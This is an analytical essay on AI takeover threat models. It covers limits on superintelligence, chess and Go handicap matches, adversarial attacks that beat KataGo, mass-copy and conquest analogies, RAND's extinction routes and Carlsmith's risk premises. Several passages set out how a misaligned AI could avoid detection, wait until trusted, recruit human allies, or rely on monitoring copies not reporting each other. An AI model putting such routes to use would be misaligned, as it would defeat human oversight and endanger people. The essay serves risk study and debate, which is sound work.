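The limits of logic would matter even less. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms that covers basic arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But an intruder needs to understand only one bank's software. Turing's result may hinder the defenders more, because an extension of it shows that no tool can decide, for every possible AI system, whether that system will ever do something harmful. Engineers can still sometimes prove that a particular simple program won't.

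### Too many answers to try

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A strong encryption key has 256 binary digits, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. A computer testing a billion billion keys a second would need more than 10^51 years to try them all, so a takeover plan that relied on this would fail.

But nobody has proved that an attacker must try every possible key, and conjectures about which problems are hard may be wrong. Genewein and colleagues mention that in 2026 AI systems produced candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed to solve the hardest cases of a standard logic problem grows exponentially with their size. An attacker could also steal the key or bribe someone who has it.

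Complexity limits also tend to describe the worst case. A van can visit 60 stops in roughly 10^82 orders, and for some maps, finding the shortest route may take impossibly long. Yet software routinely finds the shortest route through thousands of real addresses. A route 1% longer would nearly always satisfy the driver, and a superintelligence would likewise seldom need a perfect answer.

### Waiting for the world

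Ordinary concrete takes about four weeks to reach its design strength. A superintelligence might invent a faster kind, but it would have to make some and wait to find out how well it lasted. Two of DeepMind's limits are that moving and shaping matter takes time and energy, and that some arrangements of matter are impossible to make. Experiments also happen in real time unless someone can simulate them precisely enough, which is very hard for living things, economies and societies.

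Experiments can delay research for years. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives typical times for drug research: days or weeks to make a compound, weeks or months to test whether it is poisonous, years for trials in patients and decades to learn its long-term effects. If a project needs two years of thinking and eight of testing, it would still take eight years with infinitely fast thinking. Running many tests at once saves time only when they don't depend on each other's results. Fields in which all the research can be done on a computer, such as pure mathematics, avoid these delays, and *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) treats them separately.

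Physical work takes time, which would slow any takeover that needed a new weapon or an army of robots but would hardly affect one that relied on stolen money, existing factories and people willing to take orders. Luuk, who is generally sceptical of very fast takeovers, accepts that a disaster could come quickly if a system capable of causing it already exists and only a permission check prevents it.

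### What a better measurement buys

Some events stay unpredictable because nobody can measure the present exactly. In a chaotic system, such as the atmosphere, small errors keep multiplying. If an error starts at size e and doubles every d days, it reaches e × 2^(t/d) after t days. The forecast becomes useless once the error grows to some size L, which happens after

t = d × log₂(L/e)

days. Measuring a thousand times more accurately divides e by 1,000. This adds d × log₂(1,000) days, or about ten doubling times.

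According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024), the meteorologist Edward Lorenz noted in 1972 that errors in the position and strength of large low-pressure systems double about every three days. At that rate, making measurements a thousand times more accurate would extend the forecast by about 30 days, and making them a million times more accurate would extend it by about 60.

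Estimates of the doubling time vary. *Lorenz's View on the Predictability Limit of the Atmosphere* traces the usual two-week limit on forecasts to a 1960s estimate of five days. *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026) reports 1.5 to 2.3 days for AI weather models, and *HealDA* (2026) reports roughly one day. The thousandfold improvement could therefore extend forecasts by 10 to 50 days.

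The formula probably overstates how far ahead real weather can be forecast, because errors in small features, such as single clouds, double faster than errors in large ones. Palmer imagines a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for seven days. Halving the size of the boxes might add 3.5 days, halving it again 1.75, and so on. The total would never exceed 14 days, however powerful the computer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues estimate in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* that forecasts are now useful for about ten days and that a tenfold cut in the starting error would add at most five more. If errors of every size doubled every three days, the same cut would add ten.

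*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) seems to contradict this. It describes accurate forecasts at least 33 days ahead, made by adjusting the starting weather conditions given to an AI model. But these were hindcasts, forecasts of weather that had already happened, so the researchers could check which adjustments worked. The same adjustments helped a second AI model less, which suggests that they partly made up for the first model's faults.

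AI models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. Palmer describes a test in which Tobias Selz and George Craig made the starting errors 1,000 times smaller. The tiny errors grew very fast in physics-based models, as theory predicts, but not in an AI model.

A takeover plan that depended on the weather on one distant day would therefore be a gamble for any intelligence, but a superintelligence could avoid that gamble by choosing a plan that let it wait. Forecasters already run about 50 forecasts from slightly different starting points, and when the forecasts agree, forecasters know the weather is in a predictable state. Some aid agencies now send supplies as soon as the probability of a disaster passes a threshold set in advance. A superintelligence could likewise prepare for several outcomes and act once the situation was clear. It could also rely on broader trends,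 which are easier to predict than single days. *Living with the butterfly effect* points out that the European weather centre ECMWF has issued seasonal forecasts since 1997.

### When the information runs out

Heylighen argues that extra reasoning brings diminishing returns in most practical matters because there isn't enough reliable information to reason from. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crimes are likely, but no system could predict which person will commit which crime at which moment, because nobody has data on everyone's changing feelings and circumstances. More computing power helps most with well-structured problems such as chess and theorem proving. Heylighen adds that AI learned from knowledge people had gathered over thousands of years of dealing with the world, and that it will learn less and less from further study of the same documents.

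Heylighen seems right about single events. But a small advantage adds up for anyone who can use it often. A casino can't predict any spin of the roulette wheel, but an edge of 2.7% on each bet is enough to make it rich. Heylighen also doubts that an AI could collect the missing data by itself, since this takes people, instruments and robots. But billions of people already carry phones that record where they are and what they write, so a system that could read those records would have far more information about them than any crime statistics provide.

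AI bots recently tied with professional forecasters. Heylighen's argument predicts a tie if both have learned nearly everything they can from the evidence, but a tie would also occur if the bots were still improving and just passing the human level.

### A simulated researcher

Luuk tried to measure the returns to intelligence with a simulation, published in November 2026. In it, a simulated researcher has a list of 100 hypotheses that may turn out to be useful, sometimes mixed with duds that never are. It tests one hypothesis each turn, and can test some only after confirming others. In a basic run, every test takes the same time. The researcher's intelligence is the probability that it picks the best hypothesis available instead of one at random. Luuk sets this at 90% for a "superintelligent" researcher and 10% for a "regular" one, and measures how long each takes to make its last useful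 discovery.

In the easy version, the researcher already knows 70 of the 100 hypotheses and there are no duds. The regular researcher takes 22 tests on average and the superintelligent one takes 12.2, which makes the superintelligent one 1.8 times faster. In a noisier version, with three duds for every real hypothesis, they take 97.8 and 13.1 tests, and the superintelligent one is 7.5 times faster. Its lead grows almost entirely because the regular researcher wastes time on duds. Even a perfect researcher, which always picks the best hypothesis, takes 11.7 tests.

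Under a simple formula, a superintelligent researcher's lead over a regular one is limited. If a fraction r of the available hypotheses are useful, a researcher with intelligence β picks a useful one with probability β + (1 − β)r. With β at 0.9 for the superintelligent researcher and 0.1 for the regular one, their probabilities are 95% and 55% when half of the hypotheses are useful, a ratio of 1.7. As useful hypotheses get rarer, the ratio rises toward a limit of 9.

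Luuk also ran versions with more duds and much less initial knowledge. The superintelligent researcher finished in 10.5 units of time when tests were quick, as they are on a computer. It needed 979 when each test took 100 times as long, as in a laboratory, but was still about nine times faster than the regular researcher. Compulsory approvals slowed it proportionally more than they slowed the regular one. On the computer, they raised its time from 10.5 to 51.5 units and the regular researcher's from 90 to 146, so its lead fell from 8.6 times to 2.8. Luuk concludes that governments should concentrate on restricting what AI systems can do and find out, rather than how intelligent they are.

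The ceiling of nine follows directly from the two intelligence levels Luuk chose, so it is less informative than it looks. When he gave the weaker researcher only a 0.9% chance of picking the best hypothesis, the ceiling rose to 100 and the lead in the noisier version rose to 21 times. Nobody knows where human scientists belong on this scale. All the researchers also work from the same list and end up with about the same knowledge, so intelligence can only get them there sooner. The model leaves out scientists who think of something that isn't on the list.

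Luuk acknowledges that the model also assumes that every test gives only a yes or a no, that the result of one test doesn't help the researcher judge other hypotheses, and that nobody can invent a faster test. He regards the fixed test time as the model's strongest assumption.

### Getting more from less

A better reasoner could learn more from each experiment. Suppose that exactly one of 1,000 equally likely hypotheses is true. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, but if each experiment can rule out half of the remaining candidates, ten are enough. Luuk expects richer experiments to save only a constant factor. In this example they save a factor of 50, and the factor would grow with the number of candidates. Few real experiments divide the possibilities so evenly, but a superintelligence should excel at designing better ones.

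A superintelligence might also get more out of existing data. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that one watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI cites this as an example of overrating pure intelligence, and later adds that three frames are too few to conclude much of anything. Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider the theory, but a long list of candidate theories isn't much use until something narrows it down. Luuk makes a similar point about the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists predicted in 1964 and didn't detect until 2012.

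Sometimes, though, the evidence for a discovery has been available for years. In 1915, Einstein used general relativity to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit that had been in print since 1859. Nobody knows how many more such discoveries could be made from data already published.

Controlling a chaotic system can also be easier than forecasting it. Another commenter at Understanding AI quotes the writer Gwern, who argues that fast control can make up for poor prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic, yet fast and fairly simple control systems keep it in place. By the doubling formula, an error that doubles every three days grows by only 26% in one day, so correcting it daily keeps it small.

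Controlling a system requires a way to act on it, and nobody has a way to steer the weather. A superintelligence that wanted to steer a market or an election would need money or an audience, and the people involved might notice and resist.

People are probably far below most of these limits. A human brain runs on about 20 watts and has to fit inside a skull small enough for birth, so it would be surprising if evolution had come close to the best possible mind. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if many systems work together. Ord lists several lower ceilings that AI might reach first. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best neural network may make poor use of that chip. Training data also lack much of what people know but can't put into words. An AI could stop at any of these ceilings and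 still be far more capable than people.

### Possible or impossible

A sceptic can show that no superintelligence could ever do a task only by showing that the task requires something impossible. This is easy for a perpetual-motion machine, and nearly as easy for a forecast of one day's weather a year ahead. But Genewein and colleagues say their six limits don't settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, restore the pre-industrial climate. Similarly, a cure for ageing would break no known law of nature, but nobody knows how many slow trials it would take to find one.

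Proving a takeover impossible would require finding a step that every route depends on and that no intelligence could carry out. None of the six limits blocks every route in this way, though waiting for experiments and building things would make some routes slow enough for people to notice.

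## Whether greater intelligence beats greater resources

If no law of nature rules out a takeover, the outcome depends on who is stronger. A superintelligence would probably start with less money, force and access than the people who might oppose it, so every takeover argument assumes that a large enough advantage in intelligence can make up for having fewer resources. Nobody can run that contest to find out how large the advantage must be, but chess players have long played a small-scale version of it by giving odds, where the stronger player starts without some pieces to make the game even.

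### An extra queen

The Elo formula predicts how well a player should do when both sides start with all their pieces:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, and E is the average score per game, with a draw counting as half a win. Once D is large, each additional 400 points divides E by about ten.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal, an amateur player rated about 1100, applied the Elo formula to a match against the engine Stockfish 14, rated 3549. The gap is 2,449 points, and 10^(2,449/400) is about 1.3 million, so titotal should score about one point in 1.3 million games. Nobody has played enough games to check this figure, and titotal thinks the real chance is lower still.

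Then titotal removed some of Stockfish's pieces and played against it. The last column below shows how many rating points each handicap was worth, calculated from the results with the Elo formula.

| Stockfish starts without | titotal's win rate | Value of the handicap |
|---|---|---|
| A rook | about 2% | 1,800 points |
| Two bishops | about 50% | 2,450 points |
| A queen | about 90% | 2,800 points |

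The samples are tiny. The queen figure comes from ten games, and the rook figure from one win in about fifty games. But even a small sample is enough to distinguish 90% from one in 1.3 million.

titotal won by playing safe and trading pieces. By the usual count, a full set of pieces is worth 39 points and a set without the queen is worth 30, so titotal began with 30% more. After both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 to 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. The extra rook helped much less because a rook usually sits in the corner until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference. A government with a large army that it can't deploy in time has a similar problem.

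Some people who expect a takeover compare humanity to an amateur playing chess against a grandmaster, and say the details don't matter because the amateur will lose. titotal answers that an amateur with an extra queen can beat something much stronger than a grandmaster. But extra pieces are worth more to better players. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, puts an extra knight at about 1,000 rating points for a player near master level, 600 for a good club player and perhaps 50 for an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece by accident anyway.

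### Engines trained to play from behind

Stockfish chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent will find the best replies. When it is a queen down, nearly every move loses against the best replies, so this method gives little preference to moves that would confuse a person. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* reports that its author beat Stockfish when he started with an extra queen, but suggests that an engine trained to play with missing pieces would probably have won easily.

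Volunteers connected with the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero have since built engines like that. They generate 100,000 to 500,000 games in which a strong network, starting without a piece, plays a network that imitates humans, and they train the engines on the results. During a game, the engine assumes that its opponent will keep making human mistakes. *Search-contempt* (2025), which describes this search method, reports that it made Leela significantly stronger when playing at odds.

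*Man and machine* (McShane, 2025) reports that in 2025 the version of Leela that starts without a knight beat Hikaru Nakamura, then the world number two, 14–2 at blitz, a fast form of chess. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura also lost 9.5–4.5 to the version without a rook and drew a match at even faster speed against the one without a queen. Kaufman runs these engines on his home computers.

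The queen-odds version has kept improving. By December 2025, a person needed to be almost an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even against it at blitz, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). That month its developers gave it a new network about 50 points stronger in tests against other programs. In *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, Kaufman, who was 78, wrote that he generally lost to the previous version at blitz despite his extra queen, but generally won when he had more time.

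Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a slightly smaller handicap, in which Leela gives up its queen and the opponent gives up a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games. Several grandmasters tried, but only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14.

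An amateur beat one superhuman engine nine times in ten with an advantage that isn't enough for many masters against another, at least in fast games. Anyone who had used titotal's results to decide how many extra pieces were safe would have been badly wrong, because those results came from games against an engine that had never learned to play with a handicap.

The time human players have to think makes a large difference. In blitz games that it started without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2909 against players from the world's top 50. In Jerusalem, where its opponents had 90 minutes each and were much weaker on average, it performed at 2321. Leela Chess Zero puts the difference between fast and slow play at about 600 points, because people with time to think make fewer of the mistakes the engine relies on. Even so, everyone who beat it from a rook up in Jerusalem played at 97% accuracy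 or better, as measured by Stockfish.

A player with a superhuman ability to search for options can still lose if a large enough handicap leaves it few options. In the discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess describes beating the engine Leela after about ten attempts when it started without its bishops and knights. The commenter attributed the win to the engine having so few possible moves with only a queen and two rooks that a careful beginner could check each one.

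Leela also had the advantage of being able to lose any number of training games without consequence. A superintelligence couldn't rehearse taking over the world hundreds of thousands of times, although it could practise parts of the job, such as hacking, or test its plans on simulated people.

### Two stones, and a blind spot

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against the program KataGo. As the weaker player, he started each game with a handicap of two extra stones on the board. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese report on the second game, the handicap was worth about 17 points, and Shin had five hours a game while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns. The organisers chose these terms to make the chances roughly equal, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

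The Korean journalist 강 (2026) reports in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* that Shin lost the first game heavily and won the other two. In the second game, like titotal, he used his advantage to simplify the game, starting with a long standard sequence that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up.

People have also beaten Go programs without any handicap by finding a flaw. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Their best one gets KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo then fails to defend until the whole group is lost. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but otherwise plays so badly that amateurs beat it. Human experts have learned to use the same method without a computer.

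KataGo's developer tried to fix the flaw by adding such positions to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others: nine rounds of training against ever-newer attackers, and a different type of neural network. Both kinds of extra training stopped the original attack, but newly trained attackers beat all three defences, and the different type of network was still vulnerable to the ring trick. After the nine rounds, a new attacker won 81% of games, though it was trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. The newest version of KataGo in the study was from May 2024, so the results don't settle whether the version Shin played still has the flaw.

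A superintelligence might also have blind spots like this, which people could find and use to beat it. But Wang, Gleave and their team could run KataGo as often as they liked, and it didn't change while they studied it. Developers would have the same advantage over a system whose copies they still controlled. They would probably lose that advantage once the system was free to notice its defeats and repair itself. People would also need to be able to steer the contest towards the flaw, as they can with the drawn positions that chess engines misjudge.

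### What a board leaves out

Chess has no secrecy, betrayal or new technology, all of which titotal accepts would favour the more intelligent side in a real conflict. Both chess players can see all the pieces and know that the game has started, whereas in a real conflict one side might prepare for years before the other knew about it. A player also cannot persuade an enemy bishop to change sides or invent a new piece halfway through. *Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?* adds that the stronger player might be able to copy itself or bribe its opponents.

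One of titotal's readers gives a counterexample from strategy video games. Computer opponents often get extra resources at the harder settings, and good players still beat them. But those opponents follow fairly predictable routines, and the player can start again after losing.

The rules of chess also protect the engine, because its opponent can't make two moves at once, call in the army or unplug it. The gap in resources could also be far larger than a queen. titotal imagines a rogue system that people discover early, while it still depends on them for electricity and servers. Every military in the world is against it, and its intelligence wouldn't help much against a missile already on its way to the building.

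These games show that a resource advantage can beat a huge gap in skill. The advantage needed depends heavily on how much time people have, how many options they can close off and whether their opponent has prepared for being behind. We can't work out from the games how many soldiers or dollars would be equivalent to a queen.

### Winning by numbers

The AI side might not be outnumbered. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the research and grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI could defeat humanity even if it were no smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for a year.

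Suppose training an AI takes 10^30 operations over a year and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second. The same computers could then supply 10^16 seconds of running time a year, enough to run about 317 million copies continuously. Karnofsky compares such a population to 5–10% of the world's working-age people. The copies could do research, earn money and pay people to do physical work. If they could secure a site where they controlled their own computers and people couldn't shut them down, their population could keep growing from there.

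His argument doesn't require us to guess what a mind far above ours could do, since we know what hundreds of millions of capable people can do. But it works only if the copies want the same thing and can coordinate without anyone noticing. Copies of one model might find that easier than people would, because they start out identical. But they would also start out working for a company, on computers it owns and on tasks it can log. The number of copies also depends on how much computing power it takes to train the model compared with running it. If each copy needed 100 times as much computing power to run, there would be about three million of them, fewer than the number of people some large countries' governments employ.

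### Chimpanzees and conquistadors

The most common comparison is between people and chimpanzees. AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI risk, argues that people are physically weaker than chimpanzees but have power over them because people are smarter, and would win even if all the chimpanzees united against an equal number of people.

The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is good evidence that intelligence can matter more than strength, but weaker evidence about how a contest would begin. One unarmed person in a forest has no power over a chimpanzee. People gained their power over many thousands of years by accumulating tools and knowledge and by working in large groups. People also build AI systems, supply their electricity and can record what they do, whereas chimpanzees had no comparable control over the first humans. But an AI system would start with most of our knowledge,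 so it wouldn't need thousands of years to accumulate it.

Colonial conquest is a closer match because both sides were human and could plan. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec empire, which had millions of subjects, fell two years later. In 1532, Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) that a small group with modest advantages in technology and experience can conquer a much larger society if it exploits local divisions well.

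The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the people they conquered, so these cases show what better weapons and useful experience can do. They also had a lot of help. Tens of thousands of local allies fought beside Cortés, smallpox killed many of his enemies, and Pizarro arrived at the end of an Inca civil war. Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez marched about 300 men into Florida, and four survived. But the allies may be the most relevant factor. They had their own good reasons to fight the Aztecs, and many presumably thought they were using Cortés. A superintelligence that wanted human help could similarly look for people who have an enemy.

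### A lead nobody can answer

Bostrom's 2014 book defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. A government, a company or an AI system could have one. Whether anyone gets one depends partly on how far ahead the leader is when its capabilities become dangerous. If several systems of similar strength exist, each limits the others, though they might also agree to divide the world between them.

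A big technological lead isn't always decisive. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and didn't conquer the Soviet Union. It had few bombs at first, its public was tired of war and many of its leaders would have thought such an attack monstrous. An AI system might have none of those reasons to hold back, but it would still need factories and time to turn its research into working technology, and until then a lead in research wouldn't be worth much.

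A system wouldn't need an advantage in every area to win. If it could disable its opponents' communications and weapons, it might need only an ordinary force of its own. It could also do terrible damage without any prospect of ruling afterwards, so a threat model that covers only decisive advantages will miss some of the danger.

### RAND's three routes to extinction

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND, an American policy research organisation, studied the worst outcome, human extinction, in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively a threat to human survival. They reviewed the scientific literature and consulted specialists on three possible routes to extinction: nuclear war, engineered diseases and deliberate changes to the climate. They didn't estimate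 probabilities.

Human extinction would be very hard to cause because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave about 800,000 alive, which is far more than the species needs to recover.

The RAND team judged nuclear war less likely to kill everyone than engineered diseases or greenhouse gases. Even if a system could launch every existing warhead, the explosions, fallout and cooling of the climate would probably leave survivors. A system that used engineered diseases would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't kill everyone either. Much more potent greenhouse gases could in principle make the planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to make them on an industrial scale without other countries stopping them.

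They concluded that any of these would be immensely difficult and that none could plausibly happen by accident, but they couldn't rule out the last two. To succeed, a system would need to aim to cause extinction, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

The list is useful because people can watch for the last three items. The first is less clearly a requirement, because an indifferent system could in principle kill everyone by taking over the land and energy people live on, without aiming at extinction. That would take far more physical power than any of RAND's routes, and a system with that much power would already have won. The study also leaves out takeovers in which people survive, which require much less than extinction does.

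### Defenders with AI of their own

titotal suggests that a less intelligent AI that people can control might, with their help, beat a much more intelligent rogue AI. Kaufman's figures for the knight support this. If resources are worth more to a better player, an AI adviser would add its own skill and also help people make better use of the armies, money and factories they already have. A chess master with an extra queen and advice from a second-rate engine would be unlikely to lose to Leela.

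The adviser has to be on the defenders' side, though. Wang, Gleave and their team found that the attack they developed against KataGo also worked against other Go programs it had never faced. AI systems built by similar methods may share weaknesses, so one trick could defeat several AI guards. Defenders would be harder to beat this way if they used different kinds of AI systems, and ordinary software where that is enough.

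A malicious system could wait until defenders trusted it or stopped checking their other tools. Waiting is risky for it, because researchers might find a better way to examine its aims, or a rival developer might release a stronger system. If the malicious system is already widely deployed, the defenders may be using copies of it. A bank that asks one copy to look for misconduct by another, for example, relies on the first copy to report it.

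### Needing people

AI systems run on chips that wear out, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from grids that people repair. So, as S.K. argued, even a system with terrible aims would gain nothing by killing people now. This dependence is good protection against early extinction but not against a takeover, because rulers can depend on people's work without giving them power, as kings usually did with farmers.

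A patient system could wait for robots to take over mining, manufacturing and repairs, which might take decades or happen fairly quickly if AI speeds up robotics. It might not have to arrange this secretly, because companies would have commercial reasons to automate the work themselves. Once a system is widely deployed, people also begin to depend on it. If hospitals, payments and food deliveries all need the system, people can still switch it off, but they will hesitate, and they may gradually start to lose influence without any conflict.

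### Getting caught

Almost every argument for human victory assumes that people find out in time. One of titotal's readers objects that detecting deceit is a battle of wits, and that a superintelligence wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. This objection is strong against plans that rely on the system making an obvious mistake, but weaker against detection that doesn't require outwitting anyone. A power meter shows how much electricity a data centre uses whatever the system is thinking, and a human accomplice can lose his nerve.

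Patience helps a system hide only if it does nothing suspicious while it waits. If secret preparations carry a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance of discovery within ten years is about 65%. A system that behaved well for those ten years would run almost no such risk, but it would have no secret factory or stolen fortune at the end and would have to hope that people gave it power voluntarily.

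Wide deployment makes detection harder because unusual activity is difficult to pick out among billions of ordinary requests. But it also gives more people a chance to notice something odd, and a flaw that appears once in a million conversations will appear many times a day. Wide deployment also makes a malicious system harder to stop once it has been detected. One missile can destroy a server farm, but a system with copies in hundreds of data centres would keep running until many companies and governments had agreed to shut it down, and they might still be relying on it to help run their hospitals.

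## Ways of breaking the threat into steps and types

The risk of a takeover depends on whether anyone builds a hostile system, what it aims at, how strong it is and whether people would detect it in time. Analysts have tried to separate these questions so that they can answer them one at a time. Some list premises and give each a probability. Others trace a route from a cause to a harm, sort threats into types, or describe an imagined future in detail.

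### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known list of premises is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written by a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy. The paper considers AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. A system could have all three and still be well short of superintelligence.

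Carlsmith then estimates the chance that six premises will all come true by 2070. He estimates the chance of each premise given that the earlier ones are true, so multiplying the estimates gives the chance that all six come true. The forecaster Eli Lifland gave his own estimates for the same premises in *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2022).

| Premise | Carlsmith | Carlsmith's running product | Lifland |
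|---|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| 3. Building ones that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that will, but that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 75% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 90% |
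| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 80% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 95% |

Carlsmith's answer was therefore about 5%, and he would have added a percentage point or two for routes that the premises miss. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

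He gave premise 3 only 40% because he thought training against visible power-seeking might help a lot and expected ordinary tests to expose many faults before release. He was also cautious about premise 5 because a trillion dollars of damage is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, and a society that had just suffered that much would have strong reasons to act.

Lifland's estimate is 30%, almost six times Carlsmith's. Premises 3 and 5 account for most of the difference, since together they multiply the result by 3.75. Having separate premises lets the two men debate how hard it is to build safe systems and whether people could contain a failure, instead of just comparing totals.

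The method does little to make people agree, however. Open Philanthropy asked a dozen or so people to review the report, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects their estimates. The lowest is 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, who gave premise 3 a one-in-a-thousand chance. The highest is more than 77%, from Nate Soares. When careful readers of the same argument differ by a factor of millions, the product of the probabilities summarizes each reader's opinions but does not measure the risk.

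Some of the inputs are also out of date. Someone who thinks the AI agents of 2026 have confirmed the first two premises, and keeps Carlsmith's figures for the other four, gets an overall probability of about 10%.

### Problems with multiplying

Multiplying the estimates is exact if each one assumes that the earlier premises are true. Carlsmith acknowledges that people find it hard to imagine those premises being true and may treat the premises as less connected than they are.

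Suppose that a catastrophe requires four safeguards to fail, and that each has a 50% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 6%. But suppose the safeguards all depend on how competent companies and governments turn out to be. The world is equally likely to be competent, in which case each safeguard fails 20% of the time, or incompetent, in which case each fails 80% of the time. Each safeguard still fails half the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is now 21%. If three have already failed, the world is almost certainly the incompetent one, and the fourth has a 79% chance of failing rather than 50%.

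Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021), objects that long chains of premises lower the final estimate whatever the subject. People dislike giving any premise 98% because it feels overconfident. If they drift towards 50% on each premise, six premises give about 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Soares used a shorter version of the argument from Carlsmith's appendix, gave its three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, and got 77%.

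He also reversed the argument by supposing that people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers handle it competently. Someone trying to be moderate might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which leaves a 22.5% chance of survival. The numbers were only an illustration, but they show that the estimate depends heavily on which side has to prove several things at once.

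Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require several things to happen. A forecast that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, deserves a very low probability however it is worded. He added that people might survive even if one of Soares's three conditions failed. That seems right, but the reversed argument is still a useful check. Someone who accepted both the 5% chance of catastrophe and the 22.5% chance of survival would have 72.5% left over and would need to decide which estimate was too low.

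Lifland objects that people making the estimates imagine one system and ask whether it would disempower humanity, when safety requires a lasting state in which nobody anywhere deploys a system that would. If 20 developers each had an independent 10% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one would do so is 88%. He recommends thinking about "win conditions", a term from board games for positions from which a player can expect to win. One example is an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe AI systems used to monitor for dangerous ones. Carlsmith answered that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other issues, such as human misuse of AI, but he agreed that reaching a lasting safe state matters.

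The six premises also leave out some routes to catastrophe. A developer might release a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of curiosity without any strong incentive. Carlsmith deliberately excluded obedient machines in the hands of bad rulers from his total. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* tries to cover every route by which AGI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Its estimate is about 12%, half of which comes from routes in which people don't lose control of the AI. Those numbers are as subjective as Carlsmith's, but it is still a misuse of his 5% to quote it as the total risk from AI.

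### What the case for doom leaves open

Kraus (2025) reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, for Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. The review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, divides the book's argument into three questions without putting numbers on them. Kraus thinks Yudkowsky and Soares haven't settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds superhuman AI.

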